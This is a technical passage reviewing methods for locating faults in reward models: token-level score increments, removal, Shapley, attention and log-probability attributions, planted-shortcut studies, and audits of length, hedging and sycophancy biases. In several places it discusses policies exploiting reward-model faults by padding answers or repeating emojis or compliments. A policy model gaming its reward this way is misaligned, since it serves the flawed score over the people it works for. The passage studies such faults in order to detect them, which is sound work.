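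The changes in score between tokens also became far smaller. In the ordinary Llama reward model, the mean squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, or a typical jump of about 3 points, so a meaningful change of 2 points would be impossible to pick out. In the coherent version, the typical jump was about 0.24 points.

None of this shows that the score changes at the right tokens. A model could do well on half-finished responses by detecting the style of a typical winner in the first ten words and then holding its score constant, even if that style were a spurious feature.

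### Other datasets and policy training

A check for faults would often score text unlike the reward model's training data. Nikulkov tested this with three preference datasets. Halfway through the responses, a coherent Llama model trained on Skywork picked the winner in 84.6% of Skywork test pairs, 71.1% of UltraFeedback pairs and 58.0% of HH-RLHF pairs. Its accuracy on complete responses fell similarly, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%. The prefix scores were thus about as sensitive to unfamiliar data as the final score, and neither was very accurate on HH-RLHF.

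Nikulkov also ran RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models on complete responses, and reports strong gains in safety and in staying on topic, though the gains aren't uniform. The coherent 14B model scored 93.6 on safety, against 90.2 for the ordinary one, but the coherent 32B and Llama models scored slightly lower than their ordinary versions. The 14B model's overall score also fell, from 72.2 to 71.1. Coherence training looks roughly neutral for large models on this test.

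The remaining experiments concern the memory and time needed to train a policy. PPO normally trains a separate value model, a network that predicts the final score of an unfinished response. Nikulkov used a frozen coherent reward model as both the reward model and the value model. Peak memory use fell by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and a different reward model scored the resulting policy about the same as a conventionally trained one. Nikulkov also tested a version with a small trainable add-on. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the policy trained this way in 33.7% of comparisons and the conventionally trained one in 34.3%. As with RED's noisy rewards, successful training is weak evidence that any single increment is accurate.

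### Fibonacci, Rome and a line of algebra

Nikulkov's best evidence for where the increments fall is a handful of examples. In one, the response to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 where it should give 8. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The ordinary model's score jumps around so much that the error doesn't stand out. In another version, the response is correct but continues to an eleventh number, and the coherent model's score falls at that point.

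The second prompt is a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" gets the highest final score of the five answers that Nikulkov tried. Adding "GA", which makes it a city in the US state of Georgia, lowers the score, and so does calling Rome "The City of Love". The score also falls at the start of the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", but then partly recovers. In "It is Rome", the score falls at "It is" and then rises sharply at "Rome".

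This last example is the closest the paper comes to an unexpected increment. "It is" is harmless, and many people would find "It is Rome" as good an answer as "Rome". Nikulkov interprets the drop as a preference for direct answers. The drop could reflect a reasonable standard, a spurious feature learned from the data, or an accurate prediction that answers opening this way tend to score lower. Nikulkov does not check the training pairs to find out which. The final scores already show that the reward model favours the shorter answer, so the increments add only the location of the drop.

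The last example is an algebra problem in which the response has to find the larger of two numbers that add up to 3 and differ by 1. In the wrong solution, the third step goes from "2y = 2" to "y = 2". The score stays flat through the two correct steps and drops in the third, at the tokens that contain the error.

These are all selected cases, and Nikulkov gives no count of how often increments behave this well. In each case, a sound reward model penalizes a fault in the response, and the reader already knows where that fault is. The suggested check for training faults would instead have to find a fault in the reward model, even when the response may be fine.

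### Are the prefix scores really expected scores?

Nikulkov ran three tests of the property that the lemmas establish for an ideal predictor, dividing each response into 100 positions and plotting preferred and rejected responses separately.

Bias is the average gap between a prefix score and the final score. Early scores are on average lower than final scores for preferred responses and higher for rejected ones, and both gaps shrink as the response goes on. A perfect predictor would show the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of an error in the scores. For example, if the continuations of an opening end with a score of 3 or 1 equally often, the correct score for that opening is 2. The responses that end with 3 will win more of their comparisons, so 2 will look too low in a plot of winners alone. Detecting a real bias would require averaging over winners and losers together.

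The second is prediction error, which should shrink as more of the response becomes available. It does, but it doesn't reach zero just before the end because the score jumps at the end token. Nikulkov's explanation is that the response could still have changed for better or worse. This can account for part of the jump, but the end of a finished answer is often easy to predict, and a predictable token should change the score very little. The loss may account for the rest. Its Bradley-Terry term acts only on the end token, and the terms that shape the earlier scores have small weights, so the network may compute part of the final score only at the end token. That part can't be attributed to any particular word, so if a spurious feature takes effect there, the increments will show a change at the end but not its cause.

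The third test checks whether the remaining error is predictable. If a prefix score is a true expected value, the final score minus the prefix score should be uncorrelated with the prefix score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation. The final score tends to be even higher when the prefix score is high and even lower when it is low, so the prefix scores are not extreme enough. Splitting the responses into winners and losers would, if anything, push the correlation the other way. A prefix whose expected final score is 3 might get 2, and the missing point would then be credited to a later token that did not raise the expected score.

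### Could smoothing hide a fault in one token?

The smoothness term penalizes every difference between neighbouring scores, whether or not the token matters. Nikulkov's reason is that most tokens are filler, though he acknowledges a possible trade-off at the tokens that do matter. The penalty could make faults harder to diagnose, because a fault tied to one token, such as a bonus for an exclamation mark, should appear as a jump in the scores, which the term penalizes.

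An ideal predictor's score would still jump at the exclamation mark. Because of the causal mask, the score before the exclamation mark can reflect only an average over what might come next. The stop-gradient also keeps the term from pulling the score at the exclamation mark back towards the score before it.

But a real network uses the same weights at every position. If it learns from millions of filler tokens to give neighbouring tokens nearly equal scores, it may do the same at a rare token. The final score would still include the bonus, because the Bradley-Terry loss trains that score directly, but the bonus might appear gradually over the following words or all at once at the end token.

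Nikulkov's tests of each term on its own show that scores can become smooth without becoming very informative, so a smooth curve is easier to read but is not evidence that the scores are right. With the smoothness term alone, at the weight used in the main experiments, the mean squared change per token in the Llama model fell from 7.98 to 0.05. Accuracy halfway through rose only from 53.4% to 61.1%, and the prefix scores remained far from the final score. With the lookahead term alone, also at its usual weight, accuracy halfway through reached 77.9%, although the changes per token were larger.

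The combined model's scores can still change sharply, however. Its mean squared change of 0.06 adds up to 30 over a response of 500 tokens, which is enough for three jumps of 3 points. The score also drops clearly at one number in the Fibonacci example, but wrong numbers are a common kind of error, and the score might respond differently to a rare spurious token. A developer could guard against this by adding up the increments over a phrase instead of reading single tokens, or by training a second model with a lower smoothness weight and checking whether the suspicious change moves.

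### ProcessBench: errors at known positions

Of the tests in Nikulkov's paper, ProcessBench comes closest to having an answer key. It consists of step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, with the first wrong step labeled if there is one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on correct solutions, so it is low if either accuracy is low. A model that finds the first error in 30% of the faulty solutions and recognizes 90% of the correct ones as error-free gets an F1 of 45.

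Nikulkov compared the reward model's scores at the start and end of each step, and marked the step as wrong if the score fell by more than a set threshold. The threshold was the one that worked best on GSM8K, the easiest of the benchmark's four parts. The last column below gives the average over the other three parts, which did not influence the threshold.

| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 | Without GSM8K |
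|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | each step | 78.3 | 75.3 |
| Coherent Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | final answer | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | final answer | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| ImplicitPRM without a reference model | final answer | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | each step | 42.1 | 32.5 |
| Coherent Llama 3.1 8B, general preferences | preferred response | 23.7 | 21.3 |

After training on mathematics, the coherent model has the highest average among models trained without labels for individual steps, and it beats some models trained with them. Its lead is narrow and disappears when GSM8K is left out. The best model with step labels scores far higher. Size isn't the main reason, because a 7B model from the same family scores 73.5.

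The last row matters most for finding training faults, because the reward models that developers use for chat are closer to the general-preference model than to the mathematical one. The general-preference model scored only 23.7. Yet the coherent Llama model trained on the same general data picks the preferred response 84.7% of the time from the first half. Predicting which response will be preferred is evidently much easier than changing the score at the step that contains the mistake.

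The low score could mean that the increments fail to locate errors that do lower the final score, which would count against using them for diagnosis. It could also mean that the reward model hardly penalizes these errors, in which case a flat score is accurate and reveals a weakness in the model. ProcessBench can't distinguish these explanations because it compares increments with mistakes in the solution, not with the causes of the final score. Correcting the wrong step and scoring the solution again would help. If the final score rises a lot even though the increment at the error was small, the increment was misleading.

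RewardBench 2 offers weak evidence for the first reading. The general Llama model scored 67.2 on the benchmark's mathematics section, which uses complete responses, so it can tell good mathematical answers from bad ones to some extent. But the problems and scoring differ from those in ProcessBench.

A developer with a general-purpose reward model shouldn't assume that an increment will point to the right sentence. Mathematics is a demanding case because a solution can look fluent and still be wrong. The increments may work better for insults or stock phrases, which ProcessBench doesn't test.

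### Adding a measure of reliability

A developer would have an easier time if the reward model also indicated which of its prefix scores to trust. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that predict whether an unfinished mathematical solution will succeed. The training data contain 16 sampled continuations for each prefix and the number that reached the right answer. A standard model learns to output the fraction, such as 12 out of 16. The new model outputs two numbers: the estimated chance of success, $\mu$, and a concentration, $\kappa$, which is large when the estimate is dependable. Together they define a range of plausible values with standard deviation

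$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

If the estimated chance is 0.5 and the concentration is 24, the standard deviation is 0.10, so a fall to 0.4 at the next step would be unremarkable. With a concentration of 99, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the same fall deserves more attention.

When choosing among 16 candidate solutions, the method improved accuracy over a standard model by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks, depending on the underlying network. It also allowed the search to stop early when one candidate was reliably ahead, which reduced the number of generated tokens by up to a third.

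Applying this to increments would take more work, because the two numbers describe one prefix at a time, while the uncertainty of a difference also depends on whether neighbouring scores err in the same direction. If they do, the errors cancel and the difference is more reliable than either score, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues argued for RUDDER's network. The training data are also hard to reproduce for ordinary conversation, because there is no correct answer to count. A developer could instead sample continuations and score them with the reward model, but this would take considerable computation.

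A reliability estimate of this kind would filter out noise but not most training faults. If a reward model consistently adds points for flattery, the extra points are easy to predict, so the estimated reliability will be high.

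## Other ways to divide a score, and tests with planted faults

An increment is the difference in score between one prefix and a slightly longer one. Other attribution methods alter the complete response, or use weights and probabilities from inside a network. They can give the same word very different shares of the score, so a developer has to know what a method measures before treating an odd share as a sign of a fault.

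### Blanking a token

The simplest alternative is to take out one token, score the response again and subtract. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, put a "null" token in its place, so that the response keeps its length:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

$E$ is the response's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens inside the network), and $R$ is the reward model's output. If replacing a word with the null token drops the score from 2.0 to 1.5, that word gets +0.5. Both scores are for whole responses, so this method works with an ordinary reward model, whose scores for partial responses may be arbitrary.

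Doing this for every token takes one extra pass through the network per token. Wu and colleagues save time by estimating all the values at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when an embedding changes slightly:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ is the null token's. The estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass. It assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the real token to the null token, which can be badly wrong when their embeddings are far apart.

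The choice of null token also matters. Wu and colleagues used their attributions to divide the scores from a model that grades each step of a mathematical solution, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the resulting token scores. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 53.8% with the padding token as the null token and 50.3% with the end-of-turn marker, slightly below the 50.6% they got by giving every token the score of its step. They explain that the end-of-turn marker is closely tied to the completion of a response, so inserting it adds a signal that affects the grade. A developer could easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen null token for the effect of removing the original token.

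### Two emojis and one point

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to any response with at least one emoji and 0 to all others, and scores incomplete text as if it were finished. A response with two emojis therefore scores 1.

The increments are 1 at the first emoji, where the score rises from 0 to 1, and 0 at the second. Removal gives 0 for both, because the score stays at 1 when we take out only one emoji. The gradient estimate tends to fail in the same way, since a small change to one emoji doesn't affect the score while the other is there.

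Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this problem by considering every combination of the parts. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, apply them to reward models. They cut a response into $N$ units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences, and let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score for a text that contains only the units in the set $S$. Unit $i$ then gets

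$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of all units. The bracket is the change in score when unit $i$ joins the units in $S$, and the fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the units could arrive. With two emojis there are two orders. An emoji that arrives first adds 1 and one that arrives second adds 0, so each gets 0.5.

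The picture changes if the reward model gives the point only when a response has both emojis:

| Method | One emoji is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Increments | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Removal | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When one emoji is enough to raise the score, increments and Shapley values reveal the bias, but removing one emoji at a time does not. Removing both at once would reveal it, but a developer would do that only after suspecting emojis. When both emojis are needed, removal identifies both, while increments assign the gain only to the second, which could make a developer think its position matters.

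If the prefix scores are coherent, increments can miss the emoji bias, just as they can miss a length bias once the policy always pads its answers.

### The cost of Shapley values

The Shapley shares add up to the final score, provided the empty text scores 0. Units that contribute equally get equal shares, and a unit that never changes the score gets nothing. Increments can give unequal shares to units that contribute equally, as the two identical emojis show.

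The formula needs a score for every subset of the units, so a response of 10 sentences takes 1,024 scores and one of 20 takes over a million. To reduce the computation, Cao and colleagues use phrases or sentences as units for longer responses. They also use an approximation called the Owen value, which treats groups of neighbouring units as blocks that are either wholly present or wholly absent. A share for a sentence is less precise than an increment, but it may be enough to find a passage worth reading.

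Most of the subsets are also strange texts. Cao and colleagues fill the gaps with empty spaces, and a reward model trained on fluent responses may give unpredictable scores to a sentence with half its words missing. They say it would ideally be better to keep the chosen units fixed, let the policy write the rest, and average the scores. That would make the texts natural, but it would bring back the dependence on a continuation distribution and take much more computation.

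Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, treat such attributions as noisy estimates. They use SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which masks many random sets of tokens and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. Before training a policy, they convert the values into positive shares that add up to one. When the response scores above zero, a word that lowered the score therefore still gets a small positive share. This may be acceptable for training, but it removes the minus sign a developer would look for on unsafe text.

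### Attention weights

At each token, a transformer mixes information from other tokens into its internal state, in proportions set by its attention weights. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to divide the score. It takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where the model produces the final score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention units, and gives each token of the response a share of the score proportional to its average weight. The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the response, so the method adds almost no computation.

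In the emoji example, two networks that follow the same scoring rule could spread their attention differently, and one might put most of its weight on the final full stop. Cao and colleagues point out that much of the processing happens in earlier layers. By the last layer, the internal state at the full stop may already contain the information that an emoji came before it, in which case a high weight there would be weak evidence that the score depends on punctuation.

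Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the final score. If a response scores -2 because it is rude, an emoji that raised the score will still get a negative share. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest attribution methods that can separate positive from negative contributions but need more compute.

It is hard to tell from their training results whether the weights pick out the right tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained for helpful dialogue, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single reward at the end and 6.55 with attention-based shares. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens, which uses no information about which tokens mattered, gave 6.44 and so achieved most of the gain. Li and colleagues, who compared this method with RED, found that it did worse than ordinary PPO in question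 answering. They suggest that the weights do not fully capture how the reward model computes its score.

Koo and colleagues' comparison is no more decisive. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy to its starting point 54.0% of the time when training used SHAP values and 51.4% when it used attention weights. On UltraFeedback, attention did better than SHAP (61.4% to 53.8%), and SHAP also did worse than a single reward at the end (57.6%).

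### Log-probability ratios

The remaining method needs a different kind of reward model. Developers train a language model $\pi$ on preference pairs or on the correctness of final answers, and keep a copy from before this training as the reference model $\pi_{ref}$. The score of a response is the sum of

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

over its tokens, where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. A token gets a positive value if training made it more likely and a negative one if training made it less likely. ImplicitPRM, which Nikulkov compared with coherent reward models, belongs to this family.

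These values are closely related to coherent increments. A language model's probability for a prefix is the total probability of all the complete responses that begin with it. It follows that the sum of the values up to token $t$ equals

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of the complete response. The running total is therefore always a kind of average over the ways the reference model might continue, although the exponential gives high-scoring endings extra weight. This may be part of the reason that ImplicitPRM did well on half-finished responses in Nikulkov's tests.

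In the emoji example, suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that, just before the first emoji, the reference model has a 50% chance of using one somewhere in the response. Apart from a constant shared by every response to the prompt, the running total is $\log\big((e+1)/2\big) = 0.62$ before the first emoji and 1 after it. The first emoji therefore gets 0.38 and the second gets 0. A coherent reward model that learned from the same continuations would give them 0.5 and 0. Both methods reveal the bias here, but neither would if the reference model used emojis in every response.

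Some methods apply the same ratio to the policy itself. Wu and colleagues object that the result then reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference model and does not directly measure whether a step is correct. A list of the words that training has made more likely could still be a useful place to start investigating reward hacking, but it would also include the real improvements.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

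The emoji example is easy to judge because we know the scoring rule. With a real network, nobody knows in advance which words matter, so researchers have planted a spurious feature in the training data and checked whether an attribution method finds it. Two such studies are still informative, though both tested classifiers and predate most work on token-level rewards.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues modified three datasets of movie reviews and Wikipedia comments. They added nonsense words to the vocabulary, inserted them into extra training examples, and labeled those examples by a rule about the nonsense words. This made the datasets 20% larger. They then trained an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer, on the modified datasets.

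The planted rules were of three kinds. In the simplest, a single word determined the label. In another, a word counted only if a particular second word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which counts as negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Some other examples contained only one of the two words and kept their original labels, so neither word was enough alone.

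The design checks that the networks learned the rule. On test examples labeled by the rule, networks trained on the modified data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard test would not have revealed the fault.

Bastings and colleagues then had each attribution method rank the words of every test example. Precision is the share of the planted words that appear at the top of the ranking, where a rule with two words has two top places. These are the results for the rule about word order in short movie reviews:

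| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked versions | 0.77 | 0.85 |

"Size of the gradient" measures how sensitive the output is to each word but ignores the direction of the effect. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding. The gradient at the real text can be close to zero even for an important word, as with the two emojis, so integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one.

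The best method for one network was the worst for the other. Small changes within a method also affected precision. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of measuring its overall size, reduced precision from nearly perfect to between 0.34 and 0.46. With LIME on BERT, changing the token used as a blank reduced precision from 0.88 to 0.62 for the rule that needs a second word in short reviews.

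Gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, is the same calculation as Wu and colleagues' estimate with an all-zero null token. They use a padding token instead, and their networks are much larger, so the poor result may not apply to their method. But a gradient-based estimate can train a policy well in one setting and fail to find a planted word in another.

Neither study tested increments, but the rule about word order would be a hard case for them. If the network scored each prefix as if it were complete, its output should change mainly at the second planted word, because one word alone has no effect. A coherent model's output would also change somewhat at the first word, because it makes the pair more likely.

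All of these rules concern particular words. Bastings and colleagues chose them partly because highlighting words is a poor way to reveal more abstract rules, such as ones about grammar and position. A reward model's preference for long answers or a confident tone would be similarly hard to see. The planted words were also decisive and looked odd, so a highlighted "zeroa" is easy to notice. The words that a faulty reward model overrates are likely to be ordinary ones, each adding to the effects of many others.

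### Known and unknown faults

In those experiments the researchers knew which words to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the fault is.

They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. To the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, they added a signal, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur in the background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

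They then compared maps of the image regions that each attribution method marked as important. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The "ideal map" below marks only the tag, and the figures are for the plain gradient method:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.71 |
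| Sound classifier and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and sound classifier, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.42 |

In the top row, the maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they marked it about as strongly for classifiers without the fault, and slightly more strongly for dog breeds. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the classifier was faulty. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

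In the bottom row, the engineer doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the fault in this case. The figures for the plain gradient method are less clear-cut, since a similarity of about 0.4 means that the two classifiers' maps did differ. But an engineer usually has only one classifier, and a difference in maps of images without a tag would not suggest a tag as the cause.

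The researchers also tested methods that don't assign importance to parts of the input. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but was less reliable on the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the maps. Another method ranks the training images by how much they influenced a prediction. For all three signals, the top-ranked images included more with the planted signal when the classifier was faulty. This method is appealing for finding training-data faults because it points directly to the data, but the engineer has to pick a test image that contains the signal.

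Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of them were told about possible spurious signals. These were the median ratings of the faulty classifier:

| Explanation shown | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a map of important regions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
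| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had been told what to look for and saw TCAV results tended to reject the faulty classifier. Among people who had not been told what to look for, the influential images also lowered the fault-free classifier's rating from 4 to 3, so some of the doubt was unrelated to the fault.

### From classifiers to reward models

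Cao, Koo and Wu and their colleagues have since applied attribution to reward models, but they judge it mainly by how well policies train. In the experiments on increments by Li and colleagues and by Nikulkov, even the known errors in ProcessBench are in the responses, not the reward model. None of them trained a reward model on data with a planted fault and checked whether the attribution found it, so the results from classifiers are only indirect evidence about reward models.

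Some differences favour the developer of a reward model. A highlighted compliment is easier to identify as a possible fault than a blurred background, because people can read text. The responses will also often contain the relevant feature, since a policy that has learned to exploit a fault keeps producing it, whereas the engineer looking at X-rays without tags had no examples of the feature to inspect.

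Other differences make faults harder to find in a reward model than in a classifier. A classifier that follows a planted rule gives the wrong label, while a reward model may add half a point to a score that many other features also affect. Reward models also have no fixed correct answers, so a polite phrase's high share of the score may reflect what people actually want.

### Using an edit to test a suspicion

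An attribution can be useful as a hypothesis, which the developer then tests by editing the text. If increments keep rising at emojis, the developer can take 200 responses without emojis, add one to each, and compare the final scores before and after. A consistent rise is direct evidence that the reward model gives points for emojis, whatever the increments were.

Both groups of researchers used such tests to establish what the network had learned, and judged the attribution method against the results. Adebayo and colleagues decided which classifiers were faulty by adding the signal to clean images and counting how many predictions changed. Bastings and colleagues inserted their nonsense words into test examples.

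The edit has to match the hypothesis. Adding a third emoji to a response that already has two would leave the score in the example at 1, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the reward model has no fault. A positive result shows what the reward model rewards, but not which training fault caused it.

If attribution is used only to suggest hypotheses, a false alarm adds one extra test, but a miss means that nobody runs the test. This counts against removal, which can miss features that tend to repeat, such as emojis, compliments and bullet points. Using two methods that fail in different ways, such as increments and removal, would reduce the risk of a miss.

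Uninformed participants in the user study had trouble forming the right hypothesis, so even this modest role warrants caution. Readers may do better with a pattern than with single examples. Filippova and Ebert propose combining attributions across many texts to find patterns more automatically. For increments, this could mean averaging the score change for each phrase over thousands of responses and testing the top-ranked phrases with edits.

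Bastings and colleagues' design could also be adapted to test increments directly. Researchers would add a harmless phrase to the preferred response in a small share of training pairs, then train one coherent reward model on the altered data and another on the original data. They would use edits to confirm that only the first model rewards the phrase. They could then show increments from both models to readers who know nothing about the phrase, and count how many find it in the faulty model and how many report a fault in the sound one.

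## Audits of released reward models: length, formatting and safety

Researchers have also looked for faults that nobody planted in publicly downloadable reward models, by comparing final scores before and after an edit. The results show which kinds of faults a check based on increments would have to detect. None of these audits computed increments, so we can only infer from the definitions where a fault would appear in the increments, assuming the reward model is coherent.

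### Measuring the effect of one property

To test a reward model for length bias, auditors can compare its scores for a response and a longer or shorter rewrite of it, as long as the rewrite changes only the length. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses may not isolate the effect of length, because people who write long answers may also know more about the subject, and the reward model could be rewarding their knowledge.

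A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite film reviews, and found that it corrected typos whatever they asked it to change. In one test they asked it to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect the reward model's score. A misspelled review beginning "It wsa great" scored -7.6. GPT-4o's version began with "Great", had no typos and scored -5.6. Anyone who compared only these two scores would conclude that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

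Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changes the opening back to "It was great", the typos stay corrected, and the score stays at -5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, which is the right answer. For a response $y$ that has the property, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the response rewritten to remove the property, and the outer rewrite puts it back. Averaging over many responses gives the effect of the property on the score. Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the rewriter's side effects are the same on average in both directions, and if they add to the score independently of the property. If GPT-4o corrected typos only when it made a text longer, for example, the corrections would not cancel.

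To check the method, researchers took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. The double rewrite showed much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison, and they conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. One model, designed to correct another's length bias, improved on it less than the simple comparison suggested and may have begun to penalize complexity.

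Averages of increments have the same weakness as averages of scores. If the phrase "for example" gains points across thousands of responses, the reward model may be rewarding the phrase itself, or the score may rise because a useful example is likely to follow.

### Length bias in both directions

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One is an older model based on DeBERTa. The other four are recent and score near the top of RewardBench 2, and three of them belong to a series from the developer Skywork. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the series, even a 1.7-billion-parameter version can outperform a 70-billion-parameter model on all but two of the benchmarks tested.

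For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version. The last column gives the results after a correction described below.

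| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model was no better than guessing when the solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues explain that the models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the drop may come from the quality of the long solutions. Each is a single rewrite by a fairly small model, which may have added clumsy or confusing steps along with the extra words.

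The same four models give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This doesn't contradict the table, because longer responses to a wide range of prompts may be better. Reber and colleagues distrust such comparisons for this reason.

A length penalty would be hard to see in per-token score changes. Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points for 300 unnecessary tokens. If the penalty is spread evenly, each token loses less than 0.01 points, while the typical change per token in Nikulkov's coherent Llama model was about 0.24. Over 300 tokens, changes of that size from other causes would typically add up to about 4 points ($0.24 \times \sqrt{300}$), so the penalty could be hard to detect even in the total for one response. Averaging over 400 responses would reduce this noise to about 0.2 points, but comparing the final scores of long and short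 versions would be simpler.

The penalty need not be spread evenly across tokens. An opening such as "Let's go through every detail" makes a long response likely, so a large part of the drop could come at those tokens. A response that stops earlier than expected could gain points at the end token. Refitting the prefix scores to a policy that always pads can remove all of the bias from the increments, as in the stop-or-continue example.

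### A penalty for admitting doubt

A bias against hedging should be easier to locate. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and compared answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers beginning "The answer is". With hedging, correct answers outscored incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often, averaged over the five models.

On school mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer every time, even on questions where it had ranked a wrong answer first. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one only 0.7% of the time. A reward model could reasonably prefer a direct answer when it can tell that the answer is right, but this model's preference for confident wording evidently had little to do with whether it could do so.

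In a coherent version of this model, the score should fall at "not entirely sure". The fall alone would not be a fault, because hedged answers may be wrong more often in the training data. But if the correct answer follows, the score from a sound reward model should regain most of what it lost. A large drop with little recovery would be a good reason to compare the hedged and direct answers.

Faults found in one reward model may not appear in another, however. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and tests them with edits, found six potential biases in RM-Mistral-7B from 50 pairs of responses. They included preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed as a number. A developer who expected every reward model to penalize doubt would look for a lower score where this model may give a higher one.

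### When the cause is in the prompt

Some faults depend on what the user wrote. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each reward model preferred the correct answer, then added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong one. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (the DeBERTa model) of cases. The rate was also high, at 58%, for AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the recent models.

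The reward score might rise at the wrong answer. A reader who knows the right answer would notice the error, but couldn't tell whether the user's suggestion caused the rise or the reward model couldn't identify the right answer. Finding the cause requires deleting the suggestion from the prompt and scoring the same response again.

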